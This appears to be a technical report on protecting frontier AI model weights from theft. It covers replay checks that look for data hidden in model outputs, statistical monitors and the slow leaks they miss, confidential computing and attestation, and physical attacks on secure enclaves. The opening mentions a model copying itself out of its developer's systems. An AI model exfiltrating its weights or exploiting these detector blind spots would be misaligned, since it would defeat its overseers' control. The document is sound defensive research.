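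The limit is partly meant to stop a model from copying itself out of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's August 2026 report argues that the company would detect and contain such an attempt. In a review of that report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) was unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models, and called the argument about what would happen after a successful escape "very hand-wavy".

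### The dispute over partner clouds

Anthropic serves Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so machines in those companies' data centers hold the weights. In late 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, a critic publicly argued that this arrangement broke Anthropic's policy.

The argument starts from the ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The standard covers attacks by "corporate espionage teams" and makes no exception for companies that host the model. The critic reasoned that a senior executive at a cloud provider could order such a team to take the weights, and that a competent team with almost unlimited physical access to the machines could probably succeed. If so, Anthropic was not highly protected against an attacker it had said it would protect against. The critic thought an attempt unlikely,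 with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider it worth the risk over the following year. The complaint was mainly that Anthropic should meet its published commitments as written.

Much of the dispute concerned the word "insider". On May 14, 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic had amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, defined as insiders who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights". According to the policy's change log, Anthropic reasoned that dangerous misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from tricking the model than from stealing it, and that few employees were capable of theft. The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and on that reading the exclusion did not cover people at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

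A senior member of Anthropic's security team replied that ASL-3 protections apply everywhere the company deploys its models, with no exceptions for clouds, but declined to discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee first said that the critic's scenario was outside the policy, because security specialists commonly use "insider" for anyone with authorized access, including people at partner organizations. The same employee later narrowed this position, saying that the standard does cover partner staff who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights. The employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but the employee did not claim to know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

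The critic seems to have the better case on the wording. The definition of insiders appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees", an odd place for a rule about another company's staff. However, Anthropic's broader usage is common in security work, and the narrower position made the wording less important, because both sides then agreed that the standard covered at least some provider staff. The remaining question was whether those staff could in fact get the weights out.

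Public evidence doesn't settle whether a cloud provider's own staff could copy Claude's weights. Anthropic requires partners to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to deployed models. Defenders of the arrangement pointed to cloud hardware designed to keep the provider's staff out of customers' data, but a critic doubted that current hardware would withstand someone with unlimited physical access. No public test has tried such an attack on machines running Claude.

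Egress limits do little against theft by the provider itself. The provider runs the building, so its staff could in principle carry equipment out, a route that Karvonen's assumption of perfect physical security excludes. It also runs much of the network equipment, so a limit there restrains outside attackers and ordinary employees better than it restrains the provider's leadership. The provider also controls most of the flow records that might reveal a large transfer. To detect such a theft independently, Anthropic would need logs that the provider can't alter, or an auditor with access to the site.

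The February 2026 Risk Report still lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 is meant to stop. It still excludes sophisticated insiders, in nearly the same words as before, and its definition of them does not specify whether they can include a cloud company's employees.

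## Checking model answers for hidden data

An intruder or insider who took control of an inference server could in principle hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. Limits on outgoing data can do little to prevent this, because the service has to send answers to its customers. OpenAI sends out an estimated terabyte of text a day, which would be enough to carry a whole frontier model.

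The main defense researchers have proposed is to regenerate some of the answers on a trusted machine and look for differences. The evidence for it comes from open models and simulated attacks.

### What a choice of words can carry

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server's software picks a token at random, favoring those with high scores. After "the weather is", the next word might be "sunny", "cold" or "changeable". A reader can't tell whether the software picked the word at random or someone who controls the server chose it to signal something.

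An attacker who can choose freely among 200,000 tokens could hide up to $\log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17.6$ bits of data in each one. Using all of that capacity would produce gibberish, which a simple filter can catch. In 2024, Karvonen proposed a filter of this kind that measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

Fluent text leaves much less room for hidden data, but it does leave some, and nobody can count on finding it by examining the text alone. Rinberg and colleagues, whose 2025 paper set out the replay check, cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn on this point. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for any practical test there is a way to hide messages so that the test flags the text hardly more often than it flags honest text, though this method may be too slow to use. A defender therefore also needs to know which word the server should have picked.

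### Replaying an answer from its seed

Rinberg and colleagues remove most of the attacker's freedom by settling the random choices in advance. Software generates random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the chosen token is

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is a random number generated from the seed, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters.

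Suppose $T$ is 1, "sunny" scores 3.0 and "cold" scores 2.6, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.2 and 1.1. The totals are 3.2 and 3.7, so the server has to send "cold". Sending "sunny" would be a deviation, even though it is the more likely word and no reader would find it odd.

The check then works as follows:

1. A trusted system outside the inference server commits to a seed for each answer, so that nobody can pick a convenient one later.
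2. The gateway between the server and the customers logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
3. A separate verification server draws a random sample from the log and replays those answers on a trusted copy of the model.
4. At each position, it compares the token the customer received with the one the seed prescribes, and scores any difference by how easily ordinary numerical noise could explain it.
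5. Security staff investigate answers, users or machines with unusual scores.

The verification server reads the answer as sent and calculates what should have come next at every position, given the words that actually came before. If it wrote its own answer instead, one early difference would make the two texts diverge, and everything after it would be useless for comparison. The server can check all positions at once, so a chip typically processes three to five times as much text as it would when writing.

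A small random sample is enough to find answers with hidden data if they are at all common. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would include at least one of them with 99% probability, and a sample of 12,460 would include at least 100. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a developer would need roughly one verification chip for every 200,000 chips that serve customers. The sample has to be unpredictable, or an attacker could avoid hiding data in the sampled answers. The estimate also assumes that the check detects hidden data when it replays an answer that contains it, which is harder than sampling such an answer.

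### Why honest servers disagree

In practice, computers don't repeat these calculations exactly, because they round numbers as they go and the result depends on the order of the additions. A single wrong token therefore doesn't prove a fault or tampering. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

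*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, explains that this order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is processing at that moment. In mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many subnetworks, a tiny numerical difference can also change which subnetworks are used. These effects usually don't change the chosen token, but they can when two candidates are nearly tied.

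A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with the randomness turned off. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large Qwen model 1,000 times on one prompt, always choosing the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on that map had only one continuation. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, where they controlled the load, the share was 99.8%.

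Karvonen and colleagues measured how often tokens matched when they replayed answers on an Nvidia H200 chip with the correct seed and settings. They used 2,000 prompts for each setup, which gave several hundred thousand tokens.

| How the server produced the answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip type and software as the replay | 99% | 99% | 100% (rounded) |
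| Older A100 chip | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Different serving software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Weights cut to 4 bits each | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The first three rows show honest runs. The paper reports that over 98% of tokens match, which is true of the two smaller models but not always of the largest, a mixture of experts. In the bottom row, at least three-quarters of the tokens matched even with entirely different random numbers, because the model was nearly certain of them. Since so many tokens match anyway, a 95% match rate is much worse than it sounds.

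Counting matches also ignores how bad each mismatch is. The researchers therefore measure the gap, in the replay, between the total for the prescribed token $\hat{t}$ and the total for the token sent, $t^*$:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

The gap is zero when the tokens match. In the weather example, sending a word with a total of 3.69 instead of "cold" at 3.70 would give a gap of 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. Sending "sunny" would give a gap of 0.5, which is much harder to explain by rounding.

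Karvonen and colleagues cap extreme gaps, average them over many tokens, and compare the average with trusted runs. This method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. When they counted several kinds of honest hardware as normal, the standard version missed the two smallest faults planted in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It detected both when the replay used the same chips and software as the server. A developer that wants a sensitive check should therefore match its production setup closely in the replay, which gets harder the more kinds of chips it uses.

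A large difference can have an innocent cause. In November 2025 the same team tested five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Two of the companies with high scores, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably accounted for much of the difference. The replay has to match such details, or the security team will spend its time investigating harmless differences.

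Developers could instead remove the noise by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, which gives identical results on identical hardware. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this currently takes about 60% more computing. Somebody would still have to check the answers by logging them and replaying some of them.

A more immediate reason to run replays is that they find bugs. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its service, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, had gone unnoticed for weeks. I expect this reason to be more persuasive inside most companies than the threat of hidden messages, because the bugs have already happened.

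### How much data could still get out

Rinberg and colleagues did not try to guess what an attacker would do. They asked how much anyone could send without the check objecting. If the check would accept any of $|A_t|$ tokens at position $t$, the choice there can carry at most $\log_2 |A_t|$ bits, and the whole answer at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|.$$

An attacker can't hide any data at a position where the check accepts only one token. If the check accepted only one token at 98 out of 100 positions and either of two tokens at the other two, the 100 tokens could carry at most 2 bits of hidden data, compared with about 1,760 bits if the attacker could choose freely from the whole vocabulary.

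The check sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if ordinary noise could plausibly explain it. Otherwise, it is suspicious if it was among the model's highest-scoring candidates and dangerous if it was not. The check uses this ranking because the noise score alone was poorly calibrated. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens.

The tests used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters (weights), 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the channel's theoretical capacity usable and wrongly classed less than 0.01% of honest tokens as dangerous. The reported settings allow up to another 0.5% of tokens to be classed as suspicious. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens made the results slightly worse.

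Cutting a terabyte a day to 0.5% leaves 5 gigabytes a day, so copying a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 100 times in a less favorable case, which would mean roughly 100 days. Compressing the weights would shorten either time, as it would under a plain egress limit.

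The 200-fold figure probably overstates the check's practical benefit, because it assumes that the attacker would otherwise use the full capacity of every token. That attacker would be sending gibberish, which a much simpler filter would have stopped. The gain is smaller against an attacker who already has to write fluent text. On the other hand, 0.5% is an upper limit, and reaching it would require the attacker to have a great deal of information both inside and outside the data center. The researchers expect real leaks to be much slower than that.

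### Adding up evidence across answers

The security team can't decide when to act from an upper limit on the leak alone. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the scores of many tokens, because a defender can't know whether an attacker will concentrate on one customer, one machine or a small part of every answer.

The simplest rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, produces too many false alarms. In a later test with Llama-3.2-3B, 250 honest answers contained about 52,000 tokens. A false alarm rate of 0.01% per token should produce about five false alarms in those answers, and a busy service sends 250 answers in moments.

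In October, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) published *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, which describes a method that accumulates evidence across answers, treating each complete answer as one observation. Checking only whether an answer contains a mismatch would be nearly useless, because 41% to 87% of honest answers contained one, depending on the model. But honest mismatches cluster where the two leading candidate tokens were almost tied. Across the four models, between 10% and 40% of tokens mismatched in the closest ties, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the gap was widest.

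The method therefore uses seven thresholds for the gap between the two leading candidates, the lowest of which is zero. An answer trips a threshold if it contains a mismatch at a position where the gap was at least that wide. For each model, the method uses 125 trusted answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure how often honest answers trip them. A sample this small could understate the true rate by chance, so the method uses a cautious upper estimate, $q$.

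Each threshold has its own evidence score, which starts at 1. After answer number $j$, the monitor multiplies the score by

$$E_j = 1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q),$$

where $A_j$ is 1 if the answer tripped the threshold and 0 if it didn't. The number $\lambda_j$ sets how much the answer counts. The monitor works it out from earlier answers only, and sets it to zero unless the rate estimated from them is higher than $q$. It also caps $\lambda_j$ at $0.5/q$, so that no single answer can reduce the score by more than half. The alarm sounds when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

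Suppose that honest answers trip a threshold 10% of the time, so $q = 0.1$, and hold $\lambda$ at 4 for simplicity. An answer that trips the threshold multiplies the score by $1 + 4 \times 0.9 = 4.6$, and one that doesn't multiplies it by $1 - 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. For an honest server the average factor is

$$0.1 \times 4.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow. If a compromised server trips the threshold in every other answer, the score grows by a factor of $4.6 \times 0.6 = 2.76$ for every two answers. Starting with an answer that trips it, the score passes 200 at the ninth answer. If the other six scores stay at 1, this one has to reach about 1,400 to bring the average up to 200, which it does at the thirteenth.

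The limit on false alarms follows from Ville's inequality, which can be explained with gambling. Someone who starts with \$1 and plays only fair or unfavorable games, without ever going into debt, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding \$200. Likewise, an honest server's evidence score has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that calibration underestimated one of the rates gives a total of at most 1%. The team can check the score after every answer, for as long as the test runs, without weakening this guarantee.

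The 1% applies to each monitor, so a provider that ran a separate one on each of 1,000 servers could expect up to about ten of them to raise a false alarm at some point. That seems manageable, and far better than the thousand or more false alarms a year in the earlier example of a detector that watches employees.

### What the detector caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and two dense models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-32B. For each setting, they built 1,000 streams of 250 answers and recorded when the alarm sounded.

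They simulated two attackers. The less informed one controlled the server's choice of tokens but could not see the seed. The monitor caught this attacker in every stream on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarm in any of the honest streams. By comparison, alarming at the first dangerous token caught none of these attacks and went off in 98% to 100% of the honest streams. (Rinberg and colleagues had never proposed that rule for whole streams, so this is evidence against the simplest way of using their scores, not against the scores.)

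The better informed attacker knew the seed and could work out what the replay would show. Here the results depended on the model and on how fast the attacker tried to send data:

| Model | Slowest leak caught | Middle | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two mixture-of-experts models vary more between honest runs, which makes hidden data harder to detect. The researchers warn against concluding that this type of model is inherently harder to protect, because they compared only four models, which also differ in other ways. Still, Rinberg and colleagues reported their main result on one of the two, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A well-informed attacker might be able to leak data from that model slowly without being noticed, so the developer would be relying on the limit on the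 leak rate rather than on detection.

These misses seem partly fixable. A run of 250 answers is very short for a commercial service, and a longer one would let weak evidence accumulate, provided the attacker exceeds $q$. More calibration would also lower $q$. By the method's own formula, a threshold that no honest answer trips in 125 tries still gets an allowance of 5.6%, because 125 answers are too few to rule out a rate that high with enough confidence. With 12,500 trusted answers, the allowance would fall to 0.06%. Collecting that many takes few resources, and I would want the experiment repeated at that size before treating the misses as a limit of the approach. The researchers also plan a version that uses the size of each difference, since the current one records only whether an answer tripped a threshold.

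The clean record on honest traffic also deserves some caution. For each model, all 1,000 streams reused the same 250 answers in different combinations, so they are not 1,000 independent tests. The test server also handled one request at a time. A busy server processes many together, which is a major source of the variation the monitor has to tolerate. The 1% bound would still hold if the developer calibrated under realistic load, but $q$ would probably be higher and attacks harder to detect.

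### What the check depends on

The check works only if the verification server, the log and the source of the seeds are free from tampering. An attacker who controlled the inference server and could edit the log could make the record look correct. The verification server is easier to protect than the machines it checks, because it can run slowly on simple software and needs to send out little more than its verdicts. Its egress limit can therefore be very tight, and attestation could help show that it is running the expected program. But it holds another full copy of the weights, which the developer has to guard like the others.

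Judging by the two sets of results, keeping the seed from the attacker makes a large difference. To do this, the developer has to make the random choices in a separate, isolated component, or reveal the random numbers only after the server has committed to its output. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker took over the whole server, so they tested the harder case. Both simulated attacks also relied on the accomplice seeing the model's token probabilities, which some large providers do not return to customers. Withholding them is a sensible precaution, though it doesn't close the channel.

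The 1% bound depends on the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts staying the same as in the trusted period, so a new chip, a software update or a sudden change in customers' prompts may require new measurements to recalibrate the monitor. Developers change their systems often, and each recalibration needs a period in which they are confident that nobody has compromised the server, because if an attacker is already there, the monitor will be calibrated to treat the attack as normal.

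Speculative decoding, which many services use to speed up their answers, is a practical obstacle to replay. A small model proposes several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Both 2025 papers outline how a replay could handle this with extra records, but neither includes a test. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote those papers and the October 2026 one. Rinberg and colleagues thank a colleague for lessons from implementing their scheme in real settings, but they published no results from that work.

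Replaying an answer requires the model's weights. The developer can do it, as can a partner cloud that hosts the model if the developer trusts it with the seeds and logs. A provider that only rents chips to an unknown customer can't use this method to tell whether the customer is running a stolen model. Replaying also requires storing customers' prompts and answers at least until the sample is drawn, and letting another machine read some of them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that providers could limit the intrusion by counting suspicious tokens under temporary pseudonyms and looking more closely only when a count gets high.

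An alarm is a reason to investigate, since a bug can look the same as an attack. The provider might isolate the server, slow the affected accounts or regenerate the answers while it investigates. Checking every answer before sending it could block a leak directly, but customers would wait longer and the provider would have to replay every answer. Checking a sample afterward lets some data out, which is tolerable for a file that takes months to copy.

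A leak too slow to steal a model's weights could still reveal a 256-bit encryption key in a few answers, because the key is about 30 billion times smaller than a one-terabyte model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks their monitor misses could carry secrets of this size. The check also covers only the text of the answers, so it would miss data that leaves through the timing of replies, developers' accounts, backups or a stolen drive. If an encrypted copy of the weights has already left by one of those routes, the key may be all the thief still needs, so developers have good reason to keep such keys off the inference servers.

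## Confidential computing and proof of what is running

A thief who copies an encrypted model still needs the key. Confidential computing makes the key harder to get by tying it to particular machines and software. The model runs in hardware-protected memory designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading it, and a key service releases the decryption key only after attestation verifies what the machine is running.

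*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how a developer could protect a model this way. The paper presents a design and a long list of risks, but it doesn't say that Anthropic runs Claude on such a system.

Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Techniques for computing on encrypted data aren't yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. An ordinary inference server therefore holds readable weights in memory for as long as it runs, and the company that supplies the machine can read anything in that memory, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. Confidential computing hardware encrypts the memory, switches off debugging tools and blocks access even by the machine's operating system. Engineers call the protected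 area a trusted execution environment, or enclave.

### From encrypted file to running model

In the paper's design, a server gets the weights in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in the key service.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the program.
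3. The program in the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays inside, and anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the enclave can read.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the measurements and the public key. An AI chip with its own protected mode can sign a statement about itself as well.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with its list of approved configurations. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Otherwise it refuses.
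6. The enclave opens the reply, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The measuring happens in stages, with each piece of software measured before it runs. A security chip adds each fingerprint $m$ to a running value $r$ by calculating

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the two values are joined end to end. Suppose someone swaps in an altered operating system that tries to hide the change once it is running. Its fingerprint is already part of $r$, and no later program can take it out, so the final value won't match the approved one.

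The weights must then reach the AI chips, which are separate from the main processor. A chip with a protected mode, such as Nvidia's H100, can receive encrypted data and decrypt it in its own private memory. A developer can also attach a chip without such a mode to the processor's enclave, but data then travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight".

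### Where the key is kept

Much of the security depends on who runs the key service. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own, which may have built-in support for checking enclaves. However, anyone who can edit its access policy can grant themselves permission to decrypt the weights, so a single stolen administrator account could expose them. The provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service, so this option is a poor choice for a developer worried about staff at a partner cloud.

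A developer can run the key service on its own machine instead. The developer then has to protect the keys itself, reach the service over an outside network, and check attestations without mistakes, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a hard engineering task. They describe another option, a key service that runs inside the enclave so the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this. This design is harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

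One proposal for especially risky models is to keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This seems practical for a research model on a few machines, but a popular service restarts servers constantly and would need the key service online almost continuously.

### What the key service can notice

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to track down illicit decryption. These logs should be much easier to review than network traffic, because a server needs the key only when it loads the model. The table lists the entries that could matter most.

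| Entry in the log | What it could mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal: measurements not on the list | Someone altered the software or started an unapproved program | An update reached the servers before the list |
| Refusal: unknown machine | Someone is trying to open a copied file elsewhere | A technician replaced a server and didn't register it |
| Refusal: debugging switched on | Someone wants to look inside the enclave | An engineer is testing |
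| Key released, but no planned start | An intruder launched an approved program | An automatic restart |
| Change to the access policy | Someone is granting themselves access | Routine maintenance |

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a developer runs 10,000 inference servers and each restarts once a week. The key service then handles about 1,400 requests a day, and the developer's deployment system should have a record of nearly every restart. A program can compare the requests with the restart records and pass the few unmatched entries to a person. But if a badly timed software update left 1% of the servers with measurements that weren't on the approved list, the security team would get 100 refusals, all of them false alarms.

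Refusing a key request also gives defenders more time than an alarm about outgoing data, which sounds when the copy is already leaving. The thief still can't read the file after a refusal, so investigators can take days without losing anything, provided the thief has no other way to get the key.

A careful thief, however, has no reason to send a request that will fail and raise an alarm. The thief could instead copy the encrypted file and store it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later." A log without refusals is therefore poor evidence that nobody has taken the file, and the developer still needs access logs and limits on outgoing data to detect the copying.

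### What attestation can't show

A valid attestation shows that a machine started an approved program, but that program may still have flaws. An enclave can contain a Linux kernel, large code libraries such as PyTorch, and software for reading incoming data. An attacker who exploits a bug in any of them after start-up may leave the measurements unchanged. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing everything the enclave doesn't need. They also warn that if a developer fixes a flaw but leaves the old program on the approved list, an attacker can start the old program and still get the key. Taking old versions off the list too early causes the refusals described above, so the developer has to coordinate the list closely with its updates.

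Attestation also can't show that an approved program isn't sending data out. The program has to be able to decrypt the weights, and it has to send answers to customers. Only examining its code can establish that it does nothing else with the weights, so the paper calls for letting every party read the source code. An insider could still slip something in when a computer turns the source code into the program that runs. With a fully reproducible build, each party can do this step separately and check that the results are identical, so tampering during one company's build would be easy to catch.

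Attestation doesn't replace the replay check either, because someone who took control of an approved program could still hide data in its answers.

A measurement also doesn't necessarily identify the model. The paper recommends a general loading program that works with many models and contains no secrets, so two enclaves with the same measurements could be running different weights. The developer knows which model it released a key for, but a cloud provider sees only a protected program and encrypted data. If a thief ran stolen weights in an enclave, confidential computing would hide them from the provider too, making it even harder for the provider to know what its customers are doing.

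The system cannot protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The paper covers only inference, and it notes that a model could leak through insecure backups even if the enclave is sound. Weights are also usually readable during training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copy once the weights are encrypted, or training inside an enclave from the start. With enclave training, even the developer's own staff might never have direct access to the weights, which would considerably reduce the insider risk. But researchers routinely examine models' internals to study and improve them, and someone would have to build protected tools for that work too.

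### The physical attacks of 2025

The whole sequence works only if the secrets stored in the hardware stay secret. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks showing that someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat these protections cheaply. The products they tested included Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect an entire virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

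| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Brief physical access | Physical access | Physical access |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Products | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5; Nvidia's GPU attestation as a consequence |
| Intel's reply | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
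| AMD's reply | Out of scope, no fix planned | Not an AMD product | Out of scope, no fix planned |

Researchers at KU Leuven and British universities developed the Battering RAM attack. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that they considered attacks by rogue cloud employees, data center technicians, and law enforcement, as well as tampering with parts before delivery. They confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the problem. According to KU Leuven, an attacker can carry it out "without leaving any trace", so logs may not reveal it.

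Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the WireTap attack to obtain a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The hardware uses this secret key to sign its statements, so anyone who has the key can forge them.

TEE.fail, from an overlapping team, matters most for AI because it affects the newer products that protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on those products for part of its proof, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they passed Nvidia's attestation while running workloads with no protection. They attacked a processor that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. Because earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000,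 they also tested whether a hobbyist could afford it.

None of the three teams stole a frontier model. Their demonstrations against real applications mostly involved blockchain systems, and TEE.fail's AI example was a web interface for a language model. Still, a key service that accepts a forged attestation will send the key to an unprotected machine and log an ordinary, successful request.

The chipmakers did not dispute the results. AMD's reply to Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), states that the attack falls outside the product's published threat model, the list of attacks it is meant to resist. AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), takes the same position. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned and maintains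 the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

That position is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building and worries about other customers. It is much less useful to a customer that bought the technology to avoid having to trust the provider. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in many real deployments, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes companies large and small for exaggerated promises. An AI developer that wants to keep its weights from a partner cloud has the same problem, because the partner's technicians have exactly the access that the chipmakers exclude.

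### What has changed since

Intel and AMD have not fixed the processors affected by these attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't correct current processors with a microcode update (a change to the chip's built-in instructions), and the researchers expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In an April 2026 technical paper, Intel (2026) says its memory protections are meant to withstand all the kinds of software attack it lists. Against physical attacks, they only partly protect the secrecy of data and don't stop an attacker from replaying old data. They also offer only partial protection against tampering in one of the two available modes and none in the other.

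AMD has been more willing to fix flaws in firmware. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a different flaw that requires physical access and is also outside the threat model. As an extra precaution, AMD still released fixes for several generations of its EPYC server processors between November 2025 and April 2026. It disclosed the flaw in August. A developer can refuse to release keys to machines without such an update if the attestation shows which firmware version is installed.

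Some newer attacks don't need physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the "Fabricked" attack from a USENIX Security 2026 paper let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations, and it worked every time. This is more worrying for a large cloud than a $50 device, because software can spread to many servers, while a physical attacker has to enter a guarded building and work on one at a time. It is also the kind of attack these products are supposed to stop. AMD has released fixes for another flaw that a malicious host could exploit, described in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

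Chip makers also exclude some software attacks. *TDXRay* studied what a host can learn from a protected machine's patterns of memory use. AMD responded that all the techniques were known and out of scope, and advised programmers to write code that reveals less. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 experimental attack of this general type, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights.

The most useful response to the 2025 attacks has been to check which machine is requesting the key and where it is. A forged attestation is most dangerous if the key service accepts any genuine processor of the right type, because the attacker can then use their own machine. If the service accepts only processors known to be in guarded buildings, the attacker must gain access to one of those. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. The checks should be easier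 for an AI developer with a few known data centers than for a network that anyone can join. They don't protect against a provider's own technicians, who already have access to the approved machines.

### Protecting the links between chips

A frontier model is too large for one AI chip, so several chips share the work and constantly exchange intermediate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of these links out of their paper, which was a real gap at the time. According to a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the company's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, did not encrypt the links in its protected multi-chip mode.

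The Blackwell generation that followed has dedicated hardware for this. Nvidia says its B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight chips with encrypted links. A two-terabyte model spread over eight chips would put 250 gigabytes of weights on each, more than a B200 can hold, so the largest models may still need to connect more than eight chips.

Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a full rack. It encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips and 36 processors, as VentureBeat reported after the January 2026 announcement. The platform has since gone into production. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers that are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, so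 the 2025 results don't apply to it directly. None of the three teams tested it, so their results don't show that it is safe either.

### Apple's system and other deployments

Apple has run a related system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It mainly protects what users send, whereas the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper focuses equally on user data and model weights. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* required that personal data never be available to anyone but the user, "not even to Apple staff".

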